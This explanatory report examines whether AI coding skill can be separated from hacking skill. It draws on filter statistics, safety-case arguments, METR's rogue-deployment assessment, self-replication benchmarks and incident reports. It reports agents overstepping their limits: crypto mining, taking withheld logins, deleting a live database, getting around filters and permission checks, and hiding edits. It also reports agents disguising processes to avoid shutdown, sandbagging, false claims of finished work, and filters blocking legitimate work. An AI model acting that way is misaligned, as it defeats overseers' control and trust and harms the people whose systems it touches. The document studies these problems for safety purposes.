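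Zhuo and colleagues think the danger comes mainly from general reasoning and the ability to write code, which filtering doesn't address. They argue that many attacks don't depend on remembered exploits, because an attacker can study a system and work out how it might fail. Most software is so obscure that the training text contains no exploits for it, so removing published exploits would do little to protect it.

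This is Yudkowsky's red-car argument applied to training data, and the results for Opus 5 support it up to a point. Opus 5 had a good deal of attack skill without having practiced attacks. But it had presumably read plenty about security, so its results can't show how well a model that had read nothing about security would attack. Zhuo and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't test this. A test would involve training two models on the same code, one with security texts and one without, and measuring both on software repair and exploit writing. If the model without security texts repaired software just as well but could hardly exploit anything, that would seriously weaken their argument.

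Their argument is stronger when it concerns people who control a model. They assume an attacker who is technically skilled, wants money and may run an open model on private machines. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, can be weakened by cheap retraining. A filter on the developer's servers can't block requests to a copy running elsewhere. They conclude that defenders should build attacking agents, keep them inside audited cyber ranges and pass the findings on to agents that only defend.

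The last step assumes that an agent can learn from attacks and still be useful only for defence. That is hard to reconcile with their view that attack skill comes from general reasoning, unless "only defend" describes what the agent will agree to do rather than what it is able to do. In that case, its safety depends on its motivation. The attacker they describe wants to remove the safeguards, but a company running its own coding agent does not, so the argument about reasoning is the important one for the company.

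### One model with and without filters

Anthropic used request filters when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights, in June 2026. It sells Fable 5 to the public with filters on security, biology and chemistry, on attempts to copy the model, and on work that could speed up the development of advanced AI. Approved partners get Mythos 5 without the filters that would interfere with their work.

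Anthropic describes the security filter as a two-stage check. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic. When the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful security work checks it. The filter uses both results to decide whether to block the request. If it does, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead in most of Anthropic's products.

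The filter separates hacking from coding well at the extremes. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write browser exploits for ExploitBench. On coding tests, Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, close to Mythos 5's 95.5% and 80.3%, so a customer who only wants bugs fixed would hardly notice the filter.

The filters caused more trouble in command-line work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 ran into a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3% overall, against 88.0% for Mythos 5. If the refusals caused the whole difference, they lowered the score by about 18 points on the trials they affected (3.7 divided by 0.209), though some of the gap could be chance. Permitted and forbidden actions look most alike in this kind of work, because an agent on a command line installs packages, inspects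 processes and works with network connections, much like the agent repairing the build. The result fits the inseparability claim, but some of the tasks may have involved real security work, and Anthropic doesn't say which filter caused the refusals.

Having 407 attempts flagged doesn't reduce an agent's skill. Fable 5 can write exploits as well as Mythos 5 can because they are the same model, and the filter only stops customers from using that ability. Comparing the two is therefore much less informative than it looks about whether coding and hacking are separate skills.

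### How often the filters interrupt ordinary work

The filters had their highest alarm rate on FrontierBench v0.1, a set of 74 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench's developers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's filters flagged 42% of calls, across 26% of trials, while Opus 5's flagged 5% of calls, across 4% of trials. Opus 4.8 took over the flagged calls for both models. These handoffs probably explain part of the gap between Fable 5's score of 33.7% and Opus 5's 44.4%, since Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% on its own.

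The 42% may include alarms from filters other than the security filter. FrontierBench includes computational biology and work on the performance of AI chips, and Fable 5 also has filters for biology and for advanced AI development. Anthropic doesn't break the alarms down by filter, so the 42% can't be read as the rate at which the security filter mistakes coding for hacking. The drop from 42% to 5% with Opus 5 could come from either of two changes. Anthropic loosened the security filter for Opus 5, and it also gave the model the lighter biology protections of Opus 4.8 because it judged Opus 5 less dangerous in biology than Mythos 5.

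The alarms, which occurred in 42% of calls, were also concentrated in 26% of the trials. If they had been spread at random, nearly every trial would have had at least one. The filters seem to have reacted to the subject of particular tasks, or one alarm in a trial may have led to more. The affected trials contained at least 42% of the calls, so on average they had at least twice as many calls as the others.

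Long tasks are a problem even for a very accurate filter. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless calls, independently each time, then the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of n calls is

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a filter raises one false alarm in 1,000 calls, a task of 200 calls has an 18% chance of being interrupted. Nobody would notice that error rate in a chatbot, but it would annoy a software team every day. In practice false alarms cluster, so the true chance would be lower, but a filter for agents still needs a far lower false-alarm rate than a filter for single questions.

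### What a false alarm means

A filter raises a false alarm when it can't tell harmless work from harmful work with the information it has. The two may really be alike, or the developer may have set the filter to block anything doubtful, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected harmless requests to set off the filters less often over time. A developer can change that setting quickly without changing the model's abilities.

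In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5's filters caught nearly as many harmful security requests as Fable 5's did, but blocked far less defensive work, such as patching known flaws or responding to a break-in. This is evidence that many of the earlier false alarms came from overly cautious filters. If they had all come from real overlap between coding and hacking, Anthropic couldn't have removed so many without also letting through many more harmful requests.

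Even a filter that never made a mistake wouldn't show that the skills are separate. A locksmith may be easy to tell from a burglar because a customer is standing next to him, but both pick locks the same way. The probe reads the model's activations, so its success suggests that the model represents security work differently from other programming, but that might be only a difference in topic. A model can represent an exploit as security work and still use its ordinary debugging ability to finish it.

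### Finding flaws in source code

Anthropic's rules for Opus 5 are better evidence that hacking and coding overlap than the alarm rates are. Fable 5's filter blocks searches for vulnerabilities. With Opus 5, Anthropic lets every customer search source code for them, because finding bugs is a core part of writing secure software. Anthropic still blocks searches of compiled programs, which are processor instructions that people can't easily read.

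The distinction between source code and compiled programs is mostly about who is likely to be asking. People who maintain a program normally have its source code, while an attacker may have only the compiled version. Anthropic wants to block work that helps attackers more than defenders, and it judges that searching source code helps defenders more. It accepts that some people have good reasons to examine compiled programs, and it offers exemptions to security professionals who apply.

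But maintainers and attackers search for flaws in the same way. A maintainer would ask a model to look for flaws in a program's source code, which is also what Carlini and colleagues asked of Mythos Preview. Forbidding that request would make Opus 5 a worse tool for programmers, but few of them need to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so Anthropic could forbid that step. The filter therefore separates roughly the same two skills as Opus 5's test results, in which the model nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Ordinary programming gives a model practice at finding flaws and a legitimate reason to look for them.

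Even the rule about compiled programs blocks some ordinary engineering. In ProgramBench, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic considers the test a strong measure of coding on long tasks, and Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, depending on how many sessions it had. Anthropic published no score for Fable 5 because the filters block that category of work.

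### Harmful requests without stated intent

Filters have the opposite problem when a harmful request doesn't reveal its purpose. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, tested nine coding agents on about 2,200 requests for technical work that would cause harm, none of which stated a malicious purpose. A panel of language models checked that the harm was real and that the wording didn't reveal it.

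The agents' safety varied widely across areas of security, so a good result in one area is weak evidence about the others. Checking each step as the agent worked caught considerably more harm than relying on the agent to refuse the original request, but it still missed a fair share of the harmful cases. Xu and colleagues also had the agents think through the consequences of their actions before acting, which provided a meaningful part of the benefit of checking each step.

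This makes sense if harmful and harmless work share most of their steps. Reading a configuration file, opening a connection and copying data are all routine, and the harm may lie only in whose data it is and where it goes. An agent that doesn't refuse such a request may not have realized that the steps together cause harm, in which case improving its judgement would help more than improving its intentions.

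ExploitBench shows the same difficulty even where the purpose was plain. Fable 5's filters flagged nearly every attempt, but only after 27 turns on average. Early work on an exploit is largely reading and running code, so those turns may have looked like debugging.

An agent that oversteps on its own initiative is harder still to catch, because its user never made a harmful request. The team asked for a passing build, which no filter should block. Anthropic's probe screens the whole conversation, so it could flag the agent for starting to write an exploit halfway through. There would be much less evidence of misuse if the agent searched the project's configuration files for another login, since agents routinely search those files for legitimate reasons. A filter strict enough to stop that search would also stop many build repairs.

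## Safety arguments from inability, and METR's 2026 assessment of what agents can do

A developer that can't remove an agent's hacking skill or filter out every misuse of it can still argue that the agent isn't good enough to do serious harm. Developers relied on this inability argument for years, often without stating it. By 2026 Anthropic had given up most of the argument for its strongest model, and the remainder concerned abilities other than writing code.

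### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers keep a safety case up to date until they take the system out of service. A case covers only its stated use, so showing that an agent can safely repair builds in a container doesn't show that it can safely run a company's servers.

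Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, applied the method to catastrophic risks from AI. They explain the main kinds of argument by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), in jail (control), or firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). These correspond to capability, opportunity and motivation. They add a fourth kind, deference, in which people accept the word of a credible AI adviser that the system is safe.

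An inability argument has to hold with every restriction removed, even if anyone could download the model. But the developer doesn't have to assume anything about the model's motives or the security of its container. Trustworthiness is harder to establish because the developer has to show that good conduct in tests will continue in untested situations. Clymer and colleagues thought that showing this for advanced AI would probably require fundamental research advances, whereas developers could already run capability tests.

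They still rated capability tests as weak on "scalability", meaning how useful an AI system can become before the argument stops working. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous skills, such as earning enough money online to keep itself running and make copies of itself. This resembles the inseparability claim, but it is based on how much a system can do rather than how it learned to do it. They expected that as models improved, developers would move from arguments based on inability to arguments based on control, and then to arguments based on trustworthiness.

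### From a low score to a conclusion

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give a detailed inability argument about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until a test can support each one. Their example is a technical non-expert who wants to use a model to attack critical infrastructure.

| Step | What the developer claims | What has to be true for the step to work |
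|---|---|---|
| Objective | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks | The developer would notice new kinds of attack and respond in time |
| Risk model | The model can't make the non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice | The developer has picked the easiest ways to cause serious harm |
| Proxy tasks | A non-expert using the model would do worse than an apprentice on capture-the-flag exercises | The exercises predict success against real systems |
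| Evaluation | The scores are below the apprentice's level | The testers got the model's best performance |

The developer reads the table from the bottom up. Low scores show that the model can't do the exercises well enough, and if the exercises are good stand-ins, it can't help the non-expert much either. If it can't help with the easiest harmful attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. Goemans and colleagues want developers to openly list the ways each step could fail.

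They left autonomous AI systems for later work, but the template is fairly simple to adapt to the build repair. The risk model would be an agent that escapes its container and reaches the company's other machines, and the proxy tasks could be the container escapes that Marchand and colleagues devised. An inability argument based on those tasks would have failed once Claude Mythos Preview saturated them.

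### Why a low score can mislead

How much a low score proves depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Let π be the chance, judged before the test, that the model has the skill, and let q be the chance that a model with the skill fails anyway. If a model without the skill always fails, then

P(model has the skill, given that it failed) = πq / (πq + 1 − π)

Suppose a test for hacking skill misses one skilled model in ten. If a model seemed 50% likely to have the skill before the test, failing lowers that chance to 9%. If it is an excellent coding agent that seemed 90% likely to have the skill, failing lowers the chance only to 47%. So if good coders are usually good hackers, an excellent coder's low hacking score is about as likely to mean that the test missed the skill as that the model lacks it. The inseparability claim therefore weakens inability arguments even while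 models still fail the test.

When tests miss a skill that a model has, the reason is usually mundane. Better prompts, better tools and further training can greatly raise a model's score, and someone may find an improvement after release that the testers missed. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on human demonstrations of a task before concluding that the model can't do it. But the model might be able to succeed by a method that nobody demonstrated. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators may have a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on.

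A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one transcript that comes close. In a test of AI research skill, the model had several answers that scored unfairly well, and it deliberately submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. It was hiding an unfair advantage more than a skill, and Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging had not undermined its tests. Still, sandbagging removes the main advantage of an inability argument, which is that it should hold whatever the model's motives, because a low score is evidence of inability only if the model was trying.

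Even a sound inability argument can stop holding as models improve. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which developers can show by testing easier versions of a dangerous task and finding that the model fails those too. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If a dangerous task is four times as long as the tasks a model can handle, models would reach it in two doublings, which take 16 months at the first rate and a little over 9 at the second. Claude Opus 5's hacking skill rose without deliberate security training, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade meant for programmers will preserve the margin.

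### Why a better-aligned model can be riskier

Anthropic published its risk update on the day it announced Mythos Preview. It says the model appears to be the best-aligned it had released, yet rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The update assesses the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation, including Anthropic, takes actions that make serious harm more likely later, such as undermining safety research, or copying itself out and operating on its own. The assessment excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

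Anthropic estimates the chance that the model attempts such an action separately from the chance that the attempt succeeds. These are the two factors in the formula for overstepping, and a newer model can make fewer attempts but succeed in more of them. As an invented example, suppose an older model makes an attempt in one run out of 10,000 and succeeds in 10% of its attempts. It would succeed 10 times in a million runs. A newer model that makes half as many attempts, but whose attempts are three times as likely to succeed, would succeed 15 times, or 30 times if the company also trusts it with twice as many runs. Anthropic reasons similarly, writing that Mythos Preview is much more capable than earlier models, works with more autonomy, and is better at getting around restrictions because it is so good at software engineering and security.

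Anthropic was also less sure of its evidence. Earlier Claude models had given no sign of pursuing dangerous goals in heavy use, which is some reason to expect the same from a similar successor. But Mythos Preview differed from Opus 4.6 more than previous models had differed from their predecessors, so Anthropic gave this track record less weight. It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think the errors created significant risks with this model, but said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable ones. Doubts like these can raise a risk estimate even if the model's conduct has improved.

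Anthropic said that Mythos Preview might be able to do every task in these harmful scenarios, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. An inability argument, in Clymer and colleagues' sense, has to cover exactly those conditions, so Anthropic could no longer make one. It generally relied on only two remaining limits to the model's skill: the model was unreliable and poor at acting covertly.

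The rest of the case depends on safeguards and the model's motivation. To assess motivation, Anthropic looked for training tasks that might teach a model to seek power. It checked whether each task rewarded goals far beyond the task, and whether gaining resources or influence would help a model score well. No task rated highly on these criteria. This is useful evidence against a model learning large ambitions, but it is less relevant to small oversteps, which need no ambition beyond the task. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task.

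### METR's assessment at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is an outside assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on what METR could make public, and then wrote the public report. It assessed companies rather than individual models because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it.

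METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It assessed motive mainly from real incidents, cheating in its own tests and what the companies' training rewarded, and gave little weight to benchmarks designed to measure propensity. It assessed opportunity by considering whether the companies' safeguards would stop an attempt.

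METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The motive METR had in mind was to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to do this, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

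Companies already give their agents the work of setting up machines and starting programs on them, so a small rogue deployment may need little skill beyond that. Keeping a deployment running while people try to stop it is further from ordinary engineering. METR's finding rules out a safety argument from inability for small unauthorised deployments but still supports one for large, lasting ones.

The assessment was voluntary, which limits what it can show. A company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and companies could have details removed. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions. The report's age is now a bigger problem. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially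 more robust within months, and its assessment ended four months before Anthropic released Opus 5.

### What bounded coding doesn't obviously teach

METR found that agents were strongest at tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting a program, finding flaws or making code run faster. They completed projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and working out what an adversary would do.

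Feedback explains much of this difference. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes METR's finding that where agents couldn't easily make many attempts and improve, they made serious errors of judgement that competent people would be unlikely to make. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. In four runs it earned nothing. In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, an AI managing a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also made scheduling mistakes that closed the shop for three days.

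The failing build is the opposite kind of problem, because the agent can run the build again after every change and a wrong guess costs a few minutes. Let p be the chance that one attempt works. With k independent tries at a single fault, the chance of fixing it is

P(fixed) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is only 30%, an agent that gets ten tries will fix the fault 97% of the time. Now suppose the agent has to keep an operation going for 30 days, and one serious mistake on any day ends the operation. If the agent has a 97% chance of getting through each day safely, its chance of lasting the whole month is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. This is only a rough picture, because real operations allow some recovery, but it shows how the same agent can do very well at repairs and poorly at tasks where one serious mistake means failure.

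Bounded coding therefore gives an agent little practice in at least three abilities that a lasting operation needs. The first is judging which goal or plan is worth pursuing, because the team with the broken build has already decided that for the agent. The second is reliability on the first try. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared seven leading models on 36 long AI research tasks and found that the models differed more in reliability than in peak performance. It judged the agents closer to engineering optimisers than to fully autonomous researchers. The third ability is keeping an operation going, because a repair ends when the build passes.

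The evidence that skill carries over from programming to these abilities is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. The studies of autonomous work showed that models could finish programming tasks on their own, but none tested whether this skill extends to dangerous kinds of work without further training. This gap is a reason not to treat the inseparability claim as settled for long operations, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

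An agent's weaknesses also give a company only limited reassurance. They may not last, because customers want agents with good judgement that can work for weeks, and developers are trying hard to build them. Poor judgement combined with strong technical skill also makes some accidents more likely. An agent whose poor judgement would hinder it in running a secret operation might, for the same reason, wipe another team's machine by mistake.

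### RepliBench and later results

AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark, measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI designed it to track this ability and give early warning as it emerges. Its 20 task families cover four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, getting money or computing power, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. The results can also support an inability argument, because in AISI's view a model that can't do all four probably can't replicate on its own. A model that can do all four might still fail to combine them.

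Given ten attempts, the best model at the time had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. It was good at well-defined jobs such as renting a server through a provider's website, and poor at setting up lasting deployments from scratch. Some scores were hard to interpret because models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated. A low score could therefore reflect unwillingness as well as inability, a milder form of the sandbagging problem.

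AI models' success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI found that the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were still weakest at setting up copies and keeping access. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed, one of them RepliBench, had conflicting results. They stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so their rating doesn't reflect a large change that came later.

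In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole process on deliberately vulnerable laboratory machines. They told each model to break into a machine and set up a working AI system there. The Claude models installed a freely available model because they had no access to their own weights. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

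| Model | Released | Gained full control of the machine | Copied the model files | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

All three models could break in almost every time, so the improvement came entirely from the later stages, in which they had to move very large files and get a model running on an unfamiliar machine. Engineers give agents ordinary infrastructure jobs like these every day. On this task, the models had been held back by a lack of administration skill rather than hacking skill, and administration is the kind of skill developers are most eager to improve. This result is some of the best evidence for the inseparability claim outside exploit writing.

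However, the targets were very easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and kept login details where real web applications rarely do. The models also knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding exposed machines with suitable hardware would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet. They also counted a run as successful once the copy answered a request, so the 81% success rate doesn't measure whether a copy would survive for weeks while people tried to remove it.

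GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in a third of the rest, while Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of 40. The models therefore differed in willingness as well as skill, and a single success rate would not have separated these differences. Air and colleagues measured only what models can do when told to, and they note that AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate itself in its evaluations.

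### Administrators who could do harm

Companies already give people this sort of power. A system administrator can often read colleagues' files, create accounts and delete backups. Employers know that administrators could misuse this access, so they rely on administrators' motivation to behave well, and they limit the damage with logs, backups and rules that require a second person to approve the most dangerous changes. Losing the inability argument therefore doesn't by itself make an agent unfit for work.

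Schneier thinks doctors' long training gives them a moral code along with the skill to kill, and that computers have broken this link between skill and norms. People can do damage with ready-made hacking tools without having learned the trade, and often no profession has taught them its rules. His worry is about people using AI, but it applies differently to coding agents, which do have the skill. They acquired much of it from text and from tasks scored on whether the code worked, without years among colleagues who would object if they read somebody's email. Developers have to train the norms deliberately, and a mistake in that training may leave the technical skill intact.

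Training is probably only one reason administrators behave well. They can also lose their jobs or go to prison, and most have a reputation to protect. An employer can't threaten an agent in the same way, and nobody knows whether an agent would respond to such a threat as a person does. An administrator with a bad habit also harms one company at a time, while thousands of copies of a model may share a flaw and act on it in the same week.

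A record of careful work is also harder to rely on for an agent than for a human administrator, because a company may replace the model behind the agent several times in one year. Anthropic, for example, gave less weight to its earlier models' record when it assessed Mythos Preview.

Agents are easier to assess than people in one respect, because a developer can put a model through the same temptation 10,000 times with small variations before release, which an employer can't do with a job candidate. If models behaved the same way in tests as at work, this might more than make up for the missing years of training. Nobody can assume that they do, because models may recognize when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), so their conduct during real engineering work is especially valuable evidence.

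## Agents that left their bounds during ordinary engineering work

*Let It Flow* (December 2025), by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a coding agent called ROME. During training, ROME opened a connection to an outside machine and used the researchers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to do either. Anthropic has since reported that its own models overstepped their bounds during routine engineering. These cases are more relevant to the team with the failing build than incidents during security tests are, because nobody had told the agents to hack.

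### ROME's outside connection and mining

The researchers trained ROME on the kind of work that companies give coding agents. They collected code from about a million GitHub projects, along with bug reports and the changes that fixed the bugs. They also collected terminal sessions from developer forums, covering debugging, system administration and data science. They turned this material into practice tasks, each with its own container and tests to check the result, and then trained ROME with reinforcement learning.

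The researchers learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. These included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, so the researchers compared the alerts with their records of ROME's actions. They found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and that ROME had started the actions itself.

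The AI agent ROME opened a connection to an outside address, and someone there could have used it to get past the firewall. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) likens this to a hidden backdoor. ROME also mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for its training, which left less computing power for training and made it more expensive.

The researchers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning, and say the tasks neither asked for nor required them. If "instrumental" refers to Bostrom's instrumental convergence, the word is puzzling, because mining coins doesn't make a test pass. If mining didn't help with the tasks, training can't have rewarded it directly.

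Perhaps the reward didn't penalise mining. An agent that runs a mining program while passing its tests scores as well as one that doesn't, unless the score includes a penalty for the resources used, which was one of Drexler's conditions for a safe service. ROME could have picked up the idea of mining from the code and forum posts it was trained on. This explanation is a guess, and the researchers' account of the incident omits the details needed to check it, such as ROME's reasoning at the time, the number of episodes, and who would have received the coins.

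The connection and the mining needed no exploit, as far as the paper describes them. ROME had practised system administration, which routinely involves opening remote connections and starting programs on spare processors. Its workspace could evidently reach the internet, so the skills it had learned for permitted work were enough for both.

The researchers responded by training ROME to behave differently, without trying to make it less skilled. They hid temptations in ordinary tasks, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like a quick way to finish. They paired these tasks with example solutions that stayed within the rules.

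### Claude at work inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its conduct. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In several, the model searched data about other programs running on its machine and found logins that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The logins gave access to messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own models. The model occasionally kept trying to get around an obstacle after the agent software had warned it not to.

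Some of the other incidents took no special skill. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, while preparing code for a colleague, it published the code on a public website.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. That fits the definition of recklessness for most of the incidents, but not for the few in which early versions hid what they had done. One early version found a way to edit files without permission, then deliberately kept the edits out of the project's history. Hiding an edit helps the model look as if it followed the rules, which is a small goal of its own because it does nothing to finish the task.

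Anthropic's tests had not led it to expect this behavior. The early versions of Mythos Preview looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated the model's choices from its skill. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs. It also says that long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred, are hard to simulate in its automated tests. That is a good reason to give conduct during real work more weight than conduct in tests.

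Anthropic used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5 for clear problems and mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. The most common problem Anthropic describes was stating a guess as fact, which happened in 41 cases. In 16 cases, the model reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In nine, about 1% of uses, it worked around a block instead of stopping. Anthropic describes this pattern as treating a safety mechanism's refusal as an obstacle to engineer around. One would expect this from an agent that has learned to treat every error that way.

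In one of the nine cases, an employee urgently wanted some code changes merged. The changes needed two approvals, rather than the one required for a person's code, because an agent had written them. In an earlier session, the model had saved a note to itself to always record the user as the author. It tried to do so again, but a permission check stopped it, and it left the step to the user. Recording a different author takes no hacking skill. The note is more worrying than the workaround itself because it made the workaround the model's standing practice.

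Anthropic also automatically screens most internal use of its models after the fact. It found that Mythos 5 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one of these, the model bypassed a network filter after writing in its reasoning that this "could be considered evading the environment's security controls".

A rate of 1% of uses sounds much worse than a rate below 0.01% of completions, but they could describe the same behaviour, since an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one session. Suppose that it gets around a restriction in 0.005% of them, independently each time, and that a session has 200:

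P(at least one circumvention) = 1 − (1 − 0.00005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Anthropic used different criteria in the two searches, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a company deciding whether to trust an agent with a job needs to know the rate per job, and the rate per completion makes the problem look much smaller.

Two stranger cases show how hard it can be to judge an agent's motives from its actions. During a test of its abilities, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files that its task required. It planted a script that would grant it access once a more privileged user ran it, and would then delete itself. The model labelled the script clearly and told the user about it, although the self-deletion looks like an intruder covering its tracks. In the second case, several agents working on mathematics problems accidentally shared a workspace. They shut down one another's programs, and some disguised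 their own to keep them from being shut down. The agents were competing for resources that each needed to finish its task, though their behavior also looks like an instinct for survival.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and also did so to complete the user's task. When a filter wrongly rejected a code change from one development version, the model ran its own copy of the filter, worked out which part of the change had triggered it, and avoided that part. The same version tried to search the web from a sandbox that didn't allow it. It used a method similar to one that had worked for Mythos Preview in some training environments, but the attempt failed because this sandbox didn't have the flaw that the method relied on. In another case, a service accidentally logged the model out. The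 model tried common passwords, then found another way in that somebody had left open.

A nearly final version of Opus 5 was instructed not to fetch web pages with command-line tools, and to tell the user if the approved tool couldn't reach a page. In its reasoning, it first called the rule "unambiguous", then argued that reading it that way would be absurd. It then fetched a page with a command-line tool and didn't tell the user.

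Anthropic found no sign in its monitoring that either model was malicious or pursuing a long-term plan. Outside evidence is similar. No agent in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record, even in the 25 cases where an agent both overstepped and deceived someone, so METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But the catalogue contains only incidents that somebody found, so it can't show how many agents have successfully hidden an overstep.

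### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of a coding agent overstepping its bounds took much less skill than any of these. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose users make software by describing what they want. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog, the app was for browsing a database of business contacts, and after nine days of work Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. When he came back, the agent had deleted the database.

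The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The database it deleted was live, according to Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025). Lemkin seems to have believed the agent's claim that the deletion was permanent. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and Replit recovered the data.

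The agent broke an explicit rule and misinformed its user about rollback, a basic feature of the product it was part of. A more skilled agent might have known about the rollback, but the deletion required no skill beyond what the job required. An agent that builds an app on a database has to be able to change the database, and this one had access to the live copy. Lemkin had only an instruction in place during the freeze, and software that made the live database read-only would have prevented the deletion.

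### What it took to cross each boundary

| Overstep | What marked the boundary | What crossing it took |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | An instruction | Access it already had |
| Opus 5 fetches a web page by a forbidden method | An instruction | A standard command-line tool |
| Opus 5 gets a rejected code change accepted | A filter on code changes | Finding out by experiment what set off the filter |
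| Early Mythos Preview obtains withheld logins | Missing access rights | Knowing where a computer exposes data about running programs |
| Opus 5 tries to search the web from a sandbox | A block on network traffic | A flaw in the sandbox, which wasn't there |

When the boundary is only an instruction, an attempt to cross it nearly always succeeds, so the formula for overstepping reduces to

P(agent acts outside its bounds) ≈ P(attempt)

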